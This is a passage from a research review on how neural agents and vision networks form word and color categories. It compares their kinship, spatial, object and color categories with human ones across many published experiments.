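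Smith and colleagues measured complexity by the length of the rules that define the words, much as Kemp and Regier had. "Female parent" is a short rule for "mother", while a word that covers both a grandfather and a grandson needs two separate descriptions. The compressed rules took up 253 bits for the simple language and 329 bits for the complex one. Le and colleagues avoided this type of measure because it doesn't give a formula for the optimal curve. Their alternative gives a simple formula but can't be used to detect strange categories.

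The participants' mistakes also tended to make the languages simpler and less informative, much as transmission without communication did to the neural agents' color words. In a third experiment, participants had four spare words they could have used to make the language more precise, but on average it became less informative. Smith and colleagues suggest that learning can still make a system more informative as a side effect, when grouping similar things together is both simpler and more helpful to a listener.

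### How to test whether agents' kin terms are human-like

The most direct test would be to record which relatives share a word in each trained system, then use gNID, which measures the difference between naming systems, to compare that system with many human ones. Kinbank, a database of kin terms in more than 1,200 languages, provides the human data. The test would also need a baseline in which the agents' words are randomly reassigned to relatives, and systems from untrained networks to show how far the input labels alone produce human-like groups.

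A baseline is especially important because human systems are so unusual. Levinson (2012) reports in *Kinship and Human Thought* that Kemp and Regier calculated about 10⁵⁵ ways to group 56 relatives, and that the 487 human systems they examined cluster in a tiny part of this range. Levinson cautions that some of this clustering may come from common descent, since many languages inherited their systems from a common ancestor. Agents trained separately don't share ancestors, so if their systems fell in the same part of the range, descent couldn't be the reason.

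Hallam, Kirby and colleagues, in *Efficient communication drives the semantic structure of kinship terminology*, examined 1,229 kinship systems to see which differences between relatives best predict differences between their names. Generation mattered in every system. Gender, side of the family and the difference between direct ancestors or descendants and other relatives came next, while relative age and the speaker's gender mattered least. Testing for this pattern would be useful in the work of Le and colleagues, because their agents had to infer generation but received relative age as a label. If the agents' words followed generation more closely than relative age, that would be hard to attribute to the labels.

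Human kinship systems also tend to be consistent across generations. When Latin's separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother merged into Italian "zio", the words for their children merged too. Hallam, Jordan and colleagues (2024) found in *Systemic structure of kinship is shaped by evolutionary processes* that, in 84 percent of 544 languages, the terms for the parents' generation predicted those for the speaker's own generation better than they did in scrambled versions of the same system. Testing agents for this consistency would require adding cousins to the family tree.

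Le and colleagues report none of these comparisons, and no published study seems to have made them for neural agents. Each message was a single word, so the agents' words couldn't have parts the way "grandmother" and "grandfather" do.

### Spatial terms

The evidence on spatial terms is limited. Neural agents have learned to communicate about positions, but none of the experiments described here compared the agents' terms with human spatial categories.

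One reason may be that space has no equivalent of CIELAB for color or the family tree for kinship. In *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*, Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have no standard way to represent all spatial relations. The most common substitute is a set of 71 pictures of scenes, such as a cup on a table or a ring on a finger, which people describe in their own language. Seven languages have answers from at least 13 speakers each. For six of these languages, a language model's answers matched at least one speaker's in more than 90 percent of the scenes. The model did about as well without seeing the pictures, so it probably relied on what it had learned from human text. Nobody seems to have given the pictures to agents that invent their own terms.

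In *Speaking Your Language*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) had agents refer to positions in a row of numbers. The speaker saw five neighboring numbers from the row, with one hidden, and sent a message of three symbols from an alphabet of 26. The listener saw the whole row and had to pick the hidden number from a few candidates. The speaker didn't know where in the row its five numbers came from, so it usually had to describe the hidden number by its neighbors. All 16 pairs of agents succeeded more than 98 percent of the time.

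A quarter of the pairs developed messages with a separate part for position. In one pair, a symbol meaning "two places to the right of" came before two symbols for the number 18. The experimenters checked such translations by building new messages from them and sending these to the listeners. The listeners were right 30 percent of the time on average and 78 percent in the best case, compared with 22 percent without the position part and 20 percent by chance. The translations therefore captured little of how most pairs communicated. Unlike English "left of", which covers many distances, the position terms express exact distances along a line.

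In two other experiments, agents described pictures of two shapes. Feng, An and Lu (2023), in *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, used four relations, such as "right" and "top right". When speaker and listener saw different pictures of the same arrangement during training, they succeeded on new combinations close to 80 percent of the time, where chance was 5 percent. Agents that had always seen identical pictures failed this test. But the researchers had fixed the four relations in advance, so the agents could not divide space differently.

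In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages in Multi-entity Referential Games*, Akkerman, Le and Alhama (2024) placed two shapes in a grid of four cells. The agents' messages tended to describe the layout of the whole grid rather than the position of each shape. An English speaker would more likely say something like "the eagle is above the rabbit."

Earlier work with robots produced terms that look more human, but with more help from the researchers. In Steels and Loetzsch (2008), *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, pairs of robots watched a ball roll and described its movement. They formed categories with simple rules instead of neural networks, splitting each of 12 measurements, such as the ball's sideways position, into a low and a high half. This produced categories like "ends left" and "ends right", but along directions the researchers had chosen. The robots developed shared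 words only if each could work out how the scene looked from the other's position, since one robot's left could be the other's right.

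## Image games in which agents' words do not match human concepts

In most of the games described so far, researchers fixed in advance what agents could talk about, such as color coordinates, numbers or family links. Photographs leave this open, so agents can tell a dog from a car by the dog's shape, by the grass behind it, or by a numerical pattern that no person would notice. Tests later showed that agents' words depended largely on something other than object categories, although the first results had seemed to show agents forming roughly human ones.

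### Symbols for photographs

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used photographs of 463 kinds of things, such as cats, apples and cars. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection labeled by what each picture shows. A vision network already trained to classify labeled photographs processed each picture, and the agents received the activity of one of its last layers instead of the pixels. In each round of the referential game, both agents got the same two pictures of different things, and the sender chose one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.

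Every version succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. To find out what the symbols meant, the team grouped the 463 things by the symbol the sender used most often for each, then compared the groups with 20 human categories, such as mammals and weapons. They measured the match by purity, the share of things that belong to the most common category in their group. If one symbol covers six mammals and four weapons, and another covers five fruits and five vehicles, purity is 11 out of 20, or 55 percent. The agents' highest purity was 46 percent, 27 points higher than for shuffled symbols. One type of sender used only two symbols, which the team interpreted as a rough division into living and nonliving things.

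But two symbols with fixed meanings can't explain the agents' success. If one symbol meant "living" and the other "nonliving", and both kinds of picture were equally common, the two pictures would be of the same kind in half the rounds. The receiver would then have to guess, and overall success could not exceed 75 percent. These agents reached 99 percent, so their choice of symbol must have depended on both pictures. With ten equally common fixed meanings, the limit is 95 percent, and some agents with ten symbols succeeded practically every time.

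Lazaridou and colleagues tried to encourage more general meanings by showing the sender and receiver different pictures of the same two things. For a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. In the closest comparison, purity rose from 41 to 45 percent, but its margin over chance fell from 23 to 21 points, so the change brought little real improvement.

Human labels helped much more. When the sender alternated between playing the game and learning 100 English object names, purity rose to 70 percent. In a follow-up with other pictures, people who saw the English word for the sender's symbol picked the right picture out of two 68 percent of the time. Sometimes the sender used a word loosely but in a way that people could follow, such as "dolphin" for a piece of sea.

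### Agents that can communicate about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both games and then tested the trained agents on noise. Instead of the vision network's output for a picture, the agents received random numbers in the same format. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Training game | Success with the same pictures | Success with different pictures | Success with noise |
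|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents see the same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Agents see different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

They also compared which pictures each agent represented as similar. In successful runs of the same-picture game, the two agents' similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the vision network's. In the few failed runs, the agents' similarities correlated less with each other (0.39) and more with the vision network's (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). The vision network had learned human categories from labels, so the agents moved away from human categories as they learned to communicate. For example, two pictures of avocados started with a similarity of 0.82, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ended at −0.27 for the sender. The similarity between pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

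Showing the agents different pictures reduced the problem but did not solve it. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and in those runs the agents' correlation with the vision network was at most 0.40.

The noise test shows that the agents' code can work without any objects, but it doesn't show that the agents ignored objects in pictures that contained them. In the same-picture game, the sender still represented pictures of the same kind of thing as more similar than average, by 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 1.94 in the vision network's output. This remaining similarity could explain why Lazaridou and colleagues found purity above chance.

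### Why brightness works as well as "dog"

Agents can succeed at the game by using any feature that separates the target from the distractor. Suppose the target is a picture of a dog on a sunny lawn, with an average brightness of 0.62, and the distractor is a picture of a car at dusk, with a brightness of 0.41. The sender says "ba" if the target is the brighter picture and "bo" if it is the darker one. Here it says "ba", and the receiver, who sees the same two pictures, chooses correctly. In the next round the target is a dog in a dim room and the distractor is a white car, so the sender says "bo" for the dog.

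After many rounds, the agents have won every time, even though each word has referred to dogs and cars about equally often. Agents with words for "dog" and "car" would do no better on these pairs, and they would have to guess if both pictures showed dogs. The brightness code also works for noise, since two random pictures are almost never equally bright. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped target and distractor in pairs of noise inputs, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99 percent of the time, as expected if the sender compares the two inputs.

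With many distractors, "brighter" is no longer enough to identify the target, but agents with a large vocabulary could use a separate word for each narrow range of brightness. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares such codes to hashes, the short strings that computers calculate from files to identify them. A hash can identify a picture perfectly without containing any information about what the picture shows.

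### Two views of one picture

A brightness code becomes unreliable if the two agents see different versions of the target. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) randomly cropped and blurred each picture and changed its colors, separately for each agent. Their agents learned to see from scratch, using 1.3 million unlabeled ImageNet photographs. The sender had 2,048 symbols. The receiver had to find the target among 128 pictures, so guessing would succeed 0.8 percent of the time.

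| Views during training | Vision networks | Success, familiar categories | Success, new categories | Success, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

The altered views made agents somewhat worse at the game and left them unable to communicate about noise at all. This doesn't show that the symbols stood for human categories, so Dessì and colleagues measured the normalized mutual information between symbols and ImageNet categories, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For agents with separate vision networks, the score rose from 0.50 with identical views to 0.58 with altered ones.

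Those scores are inflated. With about 2,000 symbols, 1,000 categories and only 50,000 test pictures, many symbol-category pairs come up once or never, and even random symbols would score about 0.5 if all were equally common. A second measure shows the improvement more clearly. It is based on how close the categories of pictures that share a symbol are in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. This score rose from 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same score the team got by directly clustering the features of a self-supervised vision network.

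Some of the resulting categories are easy to recognize but have no common English name, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark. They were also useful for kinds of objects the agents had never seen in training.

### Words for sets of things

Even a game with altered views has only one target per round. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that such a game can never test whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle", because a blue circle fits both. A set of blue circles, squares and triangles would distinguish the two meanings, because only "blue" fits every shape in the set.

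Mu and Goodman (2021) compared three games in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*. In the first, the target was a single picture. In the second, both agents saw the same set of targets, such as several red triangles, mixed with distractors. In the third, the agents saw different examples of the same concept, so the message had to work for pictures the sender had never seen. One version of the games used colored shapes and 312 concepts, including combinations like "blue or rectangle". The other used photographs of birds, with species as the concepts. The receiver judged each picture separately, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

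To measure the match between messages and concepts, Mu and Goodman used a form of mutual information that subtracts the score expected by chance.

| Targets | Success, new shape concepts | Match, shapes | Success, new bird species | Match, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 98% | 0.04 | 89% | 0.05 |
| Shared set | 87% | 0.59 | 78% | 0.17 |
| Different sets | 75% | 0.66 | 73% | 0.26 |

The agents trained on single shapes did best at their own game, but they had almost no consistent names for the concepts. Their messages also worked poorly in the other games. When they had to communicate about sets, they got 56 percent right if the sets were shared and 50 percent if the sets were different. Agents trained on different sets got 83 percent right when they switched to single shapes.

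Larger sets made the messages more systematic, meaning that similar concepts got more similar messages. Giving the agents different pictures was less reliable when there was only one target, since it helped with birds but not with shapes. The messages still combined in ways that would seem odd in a human language. For example, the message for "yellow triangle" joined parts of the messages for "yellow" and "triangle", while the one for "green triangle" used no part of the message for "triangle".

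The researchers decided which pictures belonged together in every round, so the task already contained the human concepts. The experiment shows that having to communicate about groups leads agents to name those groups consistently, but not that agents would choose the same groups themselves.

### Choosing how specific to be

People adapt their words for objects to the context, as they do with colors, and may call the same animal "a dalmatian", "a dog" or "an animal". Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022), in *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, designed a game in which the sender has to make its messages more or less specific in the same way. The sender receives an object, such as a red dotted circle, and a list marking which of its attributes matter. If only shape matters, the receiver has to find a circle of any color and style. The objects are lists of three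 to five attributes instead of pictures, so the agents have no pixels to exploit.

The agents used messages consistently, with a normalized mutual information between messages and concepts of 0.90 to 0.95. They could leave out an attribute even in combinations they hadn't practiced. With four attributes of eight values each, they succeeded in 94 percent of such cases, compared with less than 10 percent for guessing. For general concepts, they used shorter messages or repeated the relevant symbols. In most versions, they seem to have developed one to three symbols meaning roughly "any", although the game didn't require them. However, the sender never had to work out which attributes mattered.

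In *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2026), the sender had to work this out from the context. The objects were again lists of attributes. One group of senders saw ten targets that shared certain attributes, along with ten distractors, while the other group saw only the targets. The receiver always saw both targets and distractors. Both groups were trained with a penalty on long messages.

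| | Sender sees only targets | Sender also sees distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Success on new concepts | 79–94% | 93–98% |
| Average message length, general to specific concepts | 10.5 to 17.2 symbols | 3.6 to 3.9 symbols |
| Match between messages and concepts | 0.81–0.87 | 0.51–0.59 |

Senders that saw the distractors usually seem to have named just one attribute that set the targets apart. If the targets were small blue circles and the distractors small red circles, "blue" was enough. This made messages short and ambiguous, but the receiver could resolve the ambiguity. Doing so was easier than it often is in conversation, because the sender's and receiver's distractors always differed from the targets in the same attributes.

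In this experiment, the lower match between words and concepts is closer to human language. Mu and Goodman treated a high match as progress because their single-picture agents had no stable words for concepts. But no human language has exactly one expression per concept. In English, "the blue one" can pick out a car or a cup. The brightness code depends on context too, but it is alien because its words have no connection to kinds of things.

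Kobrock and colleagues then let the trained senders simulate how a listener would interpret each possible message before choosing one. Senders that had learned with distractors in view shortened their messages by about one more symbol and succeeded about as often as before. Senders that had learned without distractors succeeded less often than before on five of the six sets of objects, and in one case their success rate fell from 89 to 66 percent.

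### Changing what agents see as similar

The agents' words also depend on how they see. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* by altering the agents' vision. The pictures showed 64 kinds of object, combining four colors, four sizes and four shapes, in rooms with varying walls and floors.

Before the game, each agent's vision network learned to recognize the 64 objects. Normally, the training target for a picture of a tiny red cylinder is 1 for "tiny red cylinder" and 0 for everything else. To create a color bias, the researchers lowered the 1 to 0.4 and gave 0.04 to each of the 15 other red objects. The network still recognized at least 97 percent of the pictures, but it represented all red objects as similar. Other networks got a size bias, a shape bias or all three biases.

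The researchers then froze the vision networks and had the agents play a game with two distractors. The agents could send 64 different messages, enough for one per object, but they mostly communicated the attribute they were biased toward. Their messages carried 87 percent of the possible information about that attribute and 47 percent about the others. The sender's bias influenced the language more than the receiver's. Agents with all three biases succeeded most often, at 96.8 percent compared with 95.9 percent for unaltered agents. The unaltered networks already had a strong color bias, perhaps because digital images give color directly as numbers.

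Language also influenced vision when the vision networks could change during the game. An agent that learned the language of a partner with a shape bias became better at distinguishing shapes and relied less on color. Communication made agents' representations reflect color, size and shape together more accurately. The correlation measuring this rose from 0.44 before the game to an average of 0.52 in agents that learned an existing language, and somewhat higher when both agents developed one together. The vision networks were still being trained on the 64 labels during the game, so these results show how language can shift attention among attributes that the researchers had already made relevant.

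This makes it harder to use agents as evidence about human categories. A word for "red things" may reflect a bias in the sender's vision, even if shape would have worked just as well in the game.

### Pressures from researchers and pressures on people

When agents developed codes unlike human language, researchers often changed the experiment until the codes became more human-like. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) reviews three such cases, which concern the form and structure of messages more than the categories behind them.

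| Human languages | Agents at first | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent words tend to be short | Messages are long, because long ones are easier to tell apart | Penalize length and train listeners to guess early |
| Messages develop meaningful parts, which help with new meanings | Parts develop inconsistently and don't seem to help | Periodically reset agents so that others must learn the code anew |
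| Larger communities develop more systematic languages | Group size has no consistent effect | Let agents learn at different speeds, or link speaking and listening in each agent |

The second mismatch may have been partly due to how structure was measured. Galke and Raviv cite a reanalysis by Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith, which found that the usual measure missed regularities when agents had several expressions for the same meaning. With a better measure, structure appeared reliably and did help with new meanings.

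On one reading of this history, human-like codes appear only when researchers build in the right pressures. By default, agents are only under pressure to succeed at the game, and they have enough capacity to memorize a code with no structure. If a researcher adds penalties until the code looks human, the experiment shows that those penalties are sufficient to produce such a code, but people may have arrived at theirs in another way.

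The other reading is that the additions represent conditions that people face. Speaking takes effort, children have to learn a language from scratch, and two people never see a scene from the same position. Mu and Goodman give the example of teaching a child to avoid lions, where the lesson is useful only if it also covers lions that nobody has seen yet. Bouchacourt and Baroni see a parallel between their agents' private code and the way two people in conversation settle on their own names for things.

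The second reading is more convincing when a pressure has effects it wasn't designed to have. Kobrock and colleagues penalized long messages in both groups, but only senders that saw the distractors developed short, ambiguous ones, so the penalty alone can't explain the result. These senders also used a few messages very often and most others rarely, as English and Arabic speakers do with words, although the training didn't directly reward this. The team suggests that the same pressures may have shaped human language.

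That argument is stronger for how words work than for which things they group together. Mu and Goodman, Kobrock and colleagues, and Ohmer, Duda and Bruni all supplied the concepts in their games or the attributes that defined them. Dessì and colleagues supplied neither, although they decided that cropping, color changes and blur shouldn't matter, and people had taken and selected the photographs. Their agents developed words that applied well beyond single pictures, but to groups like "dogs indoors" instead of "dogs". A dog's surroundings help to identify a photograph, and the game didn't require a word that covered dogs both indoors and outdoors.

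## Color categories in vision networks trained on photographs

Infants too young to talk pay more attention when a color changes across a category border than when it changes within a category. One stroke patient can still sort colors into categories but has trouble naming them. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) take both findings as evidence that color categories don't depend entirely on communication. They therefore looked for categories in a network with no partner to communicate with and no color words, trained only to recognize objects in photographs.

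### Borders that stay in place when the training colors move

De Vries and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a convolutional network that had been trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, so it responds to a pattern wherever it appears. The team removed the last layer, which identifies the object, froze the rest, and trained a new last layer to sort colors. The training pictures showed the word "color" in colored letters on gray, and each class was a narrow band of hues. The bands were evenly spaced around the hue circle and together covered a fifth of it. The team then showed the network the remaining hues and recorded which band it assigned each one to.

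A single test of this kind is weak evidence of color categories, because any classifier has to put a border somewhere between two bands. The test was therefore repeated with the bands shifted. Suppose one band lies at 0 degrees on the hue circle and the next at 60. A network without color categories would probably put the border near 30 degrees. If both bands move by 20 degrees, its border should move to about 50. A border that stays near 30 must come from the way the frozen layers represent color.

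The team trained 900 new layers, using each number of bands from four to nine in 150 positions. The borders clustered at about seven places on the hue circle. To measure their stability, the team calculated how far the result for one band position had to slide along the circle to match the result for another. This distance is near zero if the borders are fixed and large if they follow the bands. The distribution of these distances overlapped by 74 percent with that of a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48 percent with that of a simulation in which the borders moved with the bands. The network is therefore closer to having categories than to having none, but the distribution differed significantly from both, so its borders aren't rigid. In a follow-up with bands placed at chosen points inside each category, the borders on either side of blue were less stable than the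 one between yellow and green.

In a second method, the team searched for the borders from scratch, using only the number of borders, seven, from the first experiment. They started with 100 random sets of seven borders. For each set, they trained a new output layer to treat two narrow bands, one at each end of a proposed category, as the same color. This should take longer if a real border runs between the bands, so they stopped training early and scored each set by how much the layer had learned. They kept the best sets and replaced the others with recombinations of good ones, for 40 generations. Twelve runs produced nearly the same borders as the first experiment. The exception was the border between green and turquoise, which had also been indistinct there and is the one on which people differ most.

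The color categories also affected how the network handled shapes. The team trained another output layer to recognize 14 kinds of drawing, such as apples and ducks, with two kinds colored from each category. When they changed a drawing's color to another in the same category, the network usually still recognized it, even though another kind of drawing also had a color from that category. When the new color was outside the category, performance usually dropped steeply. The network thus seems to have used color to identify the category and shape to distinguish the two kinds of drawing within it.

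For the human comparison, ten people, including two of the researchers, matched a color in the center of a screen to one of seven colors around it. These seven shifted from trial to trial, as the bands had. People's borders also tended to stay in place, with narrow categories between red and yellow and a very wide one for green, as in the network. But the significance test measured only how well the observers agreed with one another. The team compared people with the network by plotting the two sets of borders side by side, and gives no figure for how closely they match. The observers had also used color words all their lives, so their borders aren't evidence about human vision without language.

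This match is in one respect stronger than those from the color games, because the network received colors as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) rather than as CIELAB coordinates. Along the hue circle the team used, equal steps in hue are also equal steps in RGB, so the wide green category can't simply reflect human color distances in the input. But cameras and screens use these three channels because human eyes have three kinds of cone, so RGB still partly reflects human vision.

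### The same photographs with a different task

De Vries and colleagues ran several controls to find out where the borders come from. In the most important one, they trained the same kind of network on the same ImageNet photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. This network had some stable borders, but its color classes didn't follow the order of the hues and looked much less human. The human-like categories therefore depended on the training task, not only on the colors in the photographs.

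The team took the vivid pixels from about 535,000 ImageNet photographs and divided their hues into seven clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places cluster centers so that points lie close to their nearest center. Many of the cluster borders fell near the network's category borders, though not exactly on them. Since k-means uses no information about objects, part of the pattern must already be present in how often different hues occur in the photographs. The network's first group of layers had similar borders, which fits this explanation, although the border between cyan and blue became much stronger in later layers.

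In another control, the team shifted the hues of each training picture by a random amount, so that a banana was equally likely to be any color. The resulting network no longer represented hues in their usual order. An untrained network with random weights, also tested as a control, did roughly follow the order. Its output was noisy, but its borders still showed some tendency to stay in place, so the RGB format and the network's design may add a little structure of their own. Deeper ResNets had similar borders, and so did four of five other kinds of network. The exception was VGG19, and the team suspects that its small filters make it respond more to edges than to colored surfaces.

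Shifting each picture's colors by a random amount removes the link between colors and objects. A more informative test would shift the colors of every picture by the same amount, so that all bananas became blue. If the category borders moved by that amount, they would have to come from the colors of objects. If they stayed in place, the RGB format or the network's design would be the better explanation.

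Even category borders that come from the colors of things would depend partly on the people who took the photographs and chose the labels. The control with natural and man-made scenes changed these labels. Many of the things in the pictures are also manufactured, and a school bus is yellow because someone who already had a word for yellow chose that color. The clustering may be especially sensitive to this, because it used only pixels with more than 99 percent saturation and brightness, which are probably more common on paint and plastic than on stones or fur. Photographs do have strong regularities that a network could learn. *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports that the objects in several image databases are overwhelmingly orangish, and that networks trained on such pictures share a human asymmetry in how finely they distinguish hue and color strength.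 But these databases don't show how much of this comes from nature. De Vries and colleagues suggest training networks on pictures from different cultures to see whether the networks' categories match the local ones.

The team also points out that the communication models usually include how useful or frequent each color is, and that a color's usefulness depends on the objects that have it. It concludes that the models may succeed because of these differences between colors and not because of communication as such. This objection is reasonable for models that estimate the need for each color from human naming, but weaker for the agents of Chaabouni's team, whose systems became less efficient when only the channel changed.

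### Sorting colors by finding the odd one out

A network trained on photographs has no output for a color's category. Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, solved this with a version of the odd-one-out task. Akbarinia first trained a linear probe on a frozen network's activity to find the odd one out among four pictures of a colored shape on a gray background. Three of the pictures are identical, and the shape in the fourth has a different color. The colors are random, so this training doesn't favor any category.

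The test then gives the probe a problem with no correct answer. Two of the four pictures show the color of the chip being classified, and the other two show the focal colors, or typical examples, of two human categories. If the focal colors are pink and red and the probe picks pink as the odd one out, the chip counts as red, because the probe treated red as closer to the chip's color. Akbarinia repeated this with all 28 pairs of eight categories (pink, red, orange, brown, yellow, green, blue and purple) and with 2,904 shapes. The category that won most often became the network's category for that chip. In an example on the project's website, *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, orange beats the other focal colors 95 percent of the time for one chip.

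The human data covered 209 of the chips used in the World Color Survey. For comparison, Akbarinia assigned each chip to the nearest focal color in RGB, without using a network.

| Method | Chips in the human category |
|---|---|
| Nearest focal color in RGB | 68% |
| Networks trained on ImageNet objects | up to 76% |
| CLIP, vision part only | up to 89% |
| CLIP, choosing among phrases with color words | up to 95% |

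CLIP is a system from OpenAI that learned to match pictures with their captions. It has separate networks for pictures and text, so Akbarinia could test the picture network alone. That network did better than the ones trained only on objects, although the test involved no words. Akbarinia concludes that language helps shape color categories during learning, but that the resulting categories are part of vision and don't need words to operate.

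The paper summarizes these results as vision explaining about 80 percent of the human data and language the remaining 20, while the website gives 85 and 15. Neither split should be read as a measurement of how much each contributes. CLIP differed from the object networks in its pictures as well as its captions, and it was trained on far more pictures, so the captions may not explain all of its lead. The method also takes the eight categories and their focal colors from people and tests only where the borders between them fall. Much of the agreement follows from that choice, since assigning each chip to the nearest focal color in RGB gets 68 percent of the chips right, as many as one of the two ImageNet networks. The networks' answers were more confident, however. When Akbarinia counted only confident answers, the RGB method's accuracy dropped to about a third, while the networks' accuracy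 hardly changed.

### Twenty-four tasks for one network design

Akbarinia's other experiment is better suited to finding a cause, because its networks differ only in the task they learned. It used the Taskonomy networks, which all use the ResNet50 design and learned from the same four million or so pictures, mostly of indoor scenes. One network learned to classify objects, for example, while others learned to estimate depth, find edges or remove noise.

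The networks' best agreement with the human categories ranged from 16 to 82 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing among eight categories. Networks trained on semantic tasks, such as recognizing objects or types of scene, came closest. Those trained on tasks about three-dimensional space had moderately human-like categories. Those trained on tasks that concern only the flat picture, such as removing noise or autoencoding (compressing a picture and then rebuilding it), scored near chance. The network trained to find the edges of objects in space had human-like categories, unlike the one trained to find edges in the flat picture.

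Since the design and the pictures were the same, the task must have caused these differences. In the three-dimensional tasks, a target such as depth can come from a measuring device and requires no names for objects, so human labels can't be the only source of human-like color borders. Akbarinia suggests that color categories might help to separate objects from their background, which would be useful for both semantic and spatial tasks, but the experiment doesn't test this.

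The result also weakens the special link that de Vries and colleagues proposed between color categories and object recognition. Their network trained to distinguish natural from man-made scenes did not develop human-like color categories, but a Taskonomy network trained to classify scenes did. This is possibly because the first network had only two classes to separate and could do so largely without using hue, but neither experiment varied the number of classes to test this.

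The two studies also disagree about early layers. De Vries and colleagues found much the same borders in the first layers as in the last, whereas Akbarinia found no categorical effect in the first layer and the best match in the middle of the network. A difference in method may explain some of this. Akbarinia counted how many chips fell into the human category, so a layer with stable borders in the wrong places would score low. But de Vries and colleagues reported early borders close to the final ones, which were fairly human-like, so the difference in method doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

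### Masked autoencoders and graded categories

*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, July 2026) compared eleven vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and let each patch draw information from all the others. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of a photograph, ranked highest. Two of the eleven networks were of this type. The rest had learned from object labels, from captions, or by self-distillation, in which a network learns without labels to match the output of another version of itself.

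Igali and Shamoi compared the networks with COLIBRI, a model of color naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI has 86 categories, and a color can belong to several of them to different degrees. A dark, dull red might be partly red, partly dark red and partly gray. Two colors count as similar if they belong to the same categories to similar degrees. The researchers showed each network the 330 chips as flat patches and as shaded spheres, then calculated how well the network's similarities between chips correlated with COLIBRI's.

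Some of that correlation is trivial, because colors that look alike also tend to share names. To remove this part, Igali and Shamoi used a partial correlation:

p = (r_mf − r_mc r_fc) / √[(1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_fc²)]

Here r_mf is the correlation between the network and COLIBRI, r_mc is that between the network and CIELAB distances, and r_fc is that between COLIBRI and CIELAB distances. If r_mf and r_fc are both 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.43 when r_mc is 0.5 but only 0.17 when r_mc is 0.9, because color distance then accounts for most of the network's agreement with COLIBRI.

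They also measured hard categories. They gave each chip the one COLIBRI category it fits best, grouped the chips by the network's activity, and compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, where 0 means chance and 1 a perfect match. These are the results for six of the eleven networks, using shaded spheres:

| Network | Learned from | Hard categories | Correlation with COLIBRI | Same, without CIELAB |
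|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Hidden patches | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2-base | Self-distillation | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-B | Captions | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B | Object labels | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| SigLIP-2-L | Captions | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP-L | Captions | 0.31 | 0.44 | −0.03 |

All eleven networks scored between 0.27 and 0.36 on hard categories, with overlapping margins of error. On the graded measures, both masked autoencoders were clearly ahead. The larger one reached a partial correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.28 for the best other network. The lead was smaller with flat patches.

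Igali and Shamoi think that a network trained to reconstruct pixels may preserve color more faithfully than one trained to recognize objects. All eleven networks had graded color structure in their early layers, but only the masked autoencoders kept all of it in later layers. A test on photographs also fits this idea. Linear probes recovered the main object's color best from networks trained on captions, and the background's color best from masked autoencoders, where they recovered both about equally well. The networks also differed in training images, size and training details, so Igali and Shamoi report an association and don't claim that filling in patches caused the better match.

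The lead may also arise because COLIBRI and masked autoencoders both depend on RGB. COLIBRI calculates memberships from hue, saturation and intensity, which it derives from RGB values, and masked autoencoders learn to reproduce RGB pixels. Subtracting the influence of CIELAB doesn't remove similarities that this shared dependence might produce. Subtracting RGB distances as well would show how much of the lead remains.

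### How hard and graded measures can disagree

Autoencoding gave almost no human-like categories in one study and the best human-like structure in the other. This apparent conflict may arise partly because a hard category doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose that for a turquoise chip, green wins 51 percent of comparisons in one network and blue wins 51 percent in another. The two networks put the chip in different categories, although they represent it almost identically. A third network in which blue wins 95 percent puts the chip in the same category as the second network but represents it very differently.

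Akbarinia found that layers of the ImageNet and CLIP networks put only 54 percent of chips in the same category on average, but their underlying win rates correlated at 0.63. Human naming is also graded, since people name some chips more consistently than others. CLIP's image encoder correlated with people on this gradation at up to 0.63, close to the 0.67 between British and German speakers, while ImageNet networks reached only 0.35.

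This doesn't settle the conflict, for two reasons. Akbarinia's networks for flat-picture tasks differed from the others even in their win rates, so a few close decisions don't explain why their categories looked less human-like. In Igali and Shamoi's study, masked autoencoders did about as well as the other networks on hard categories too, rather than performing at chance.

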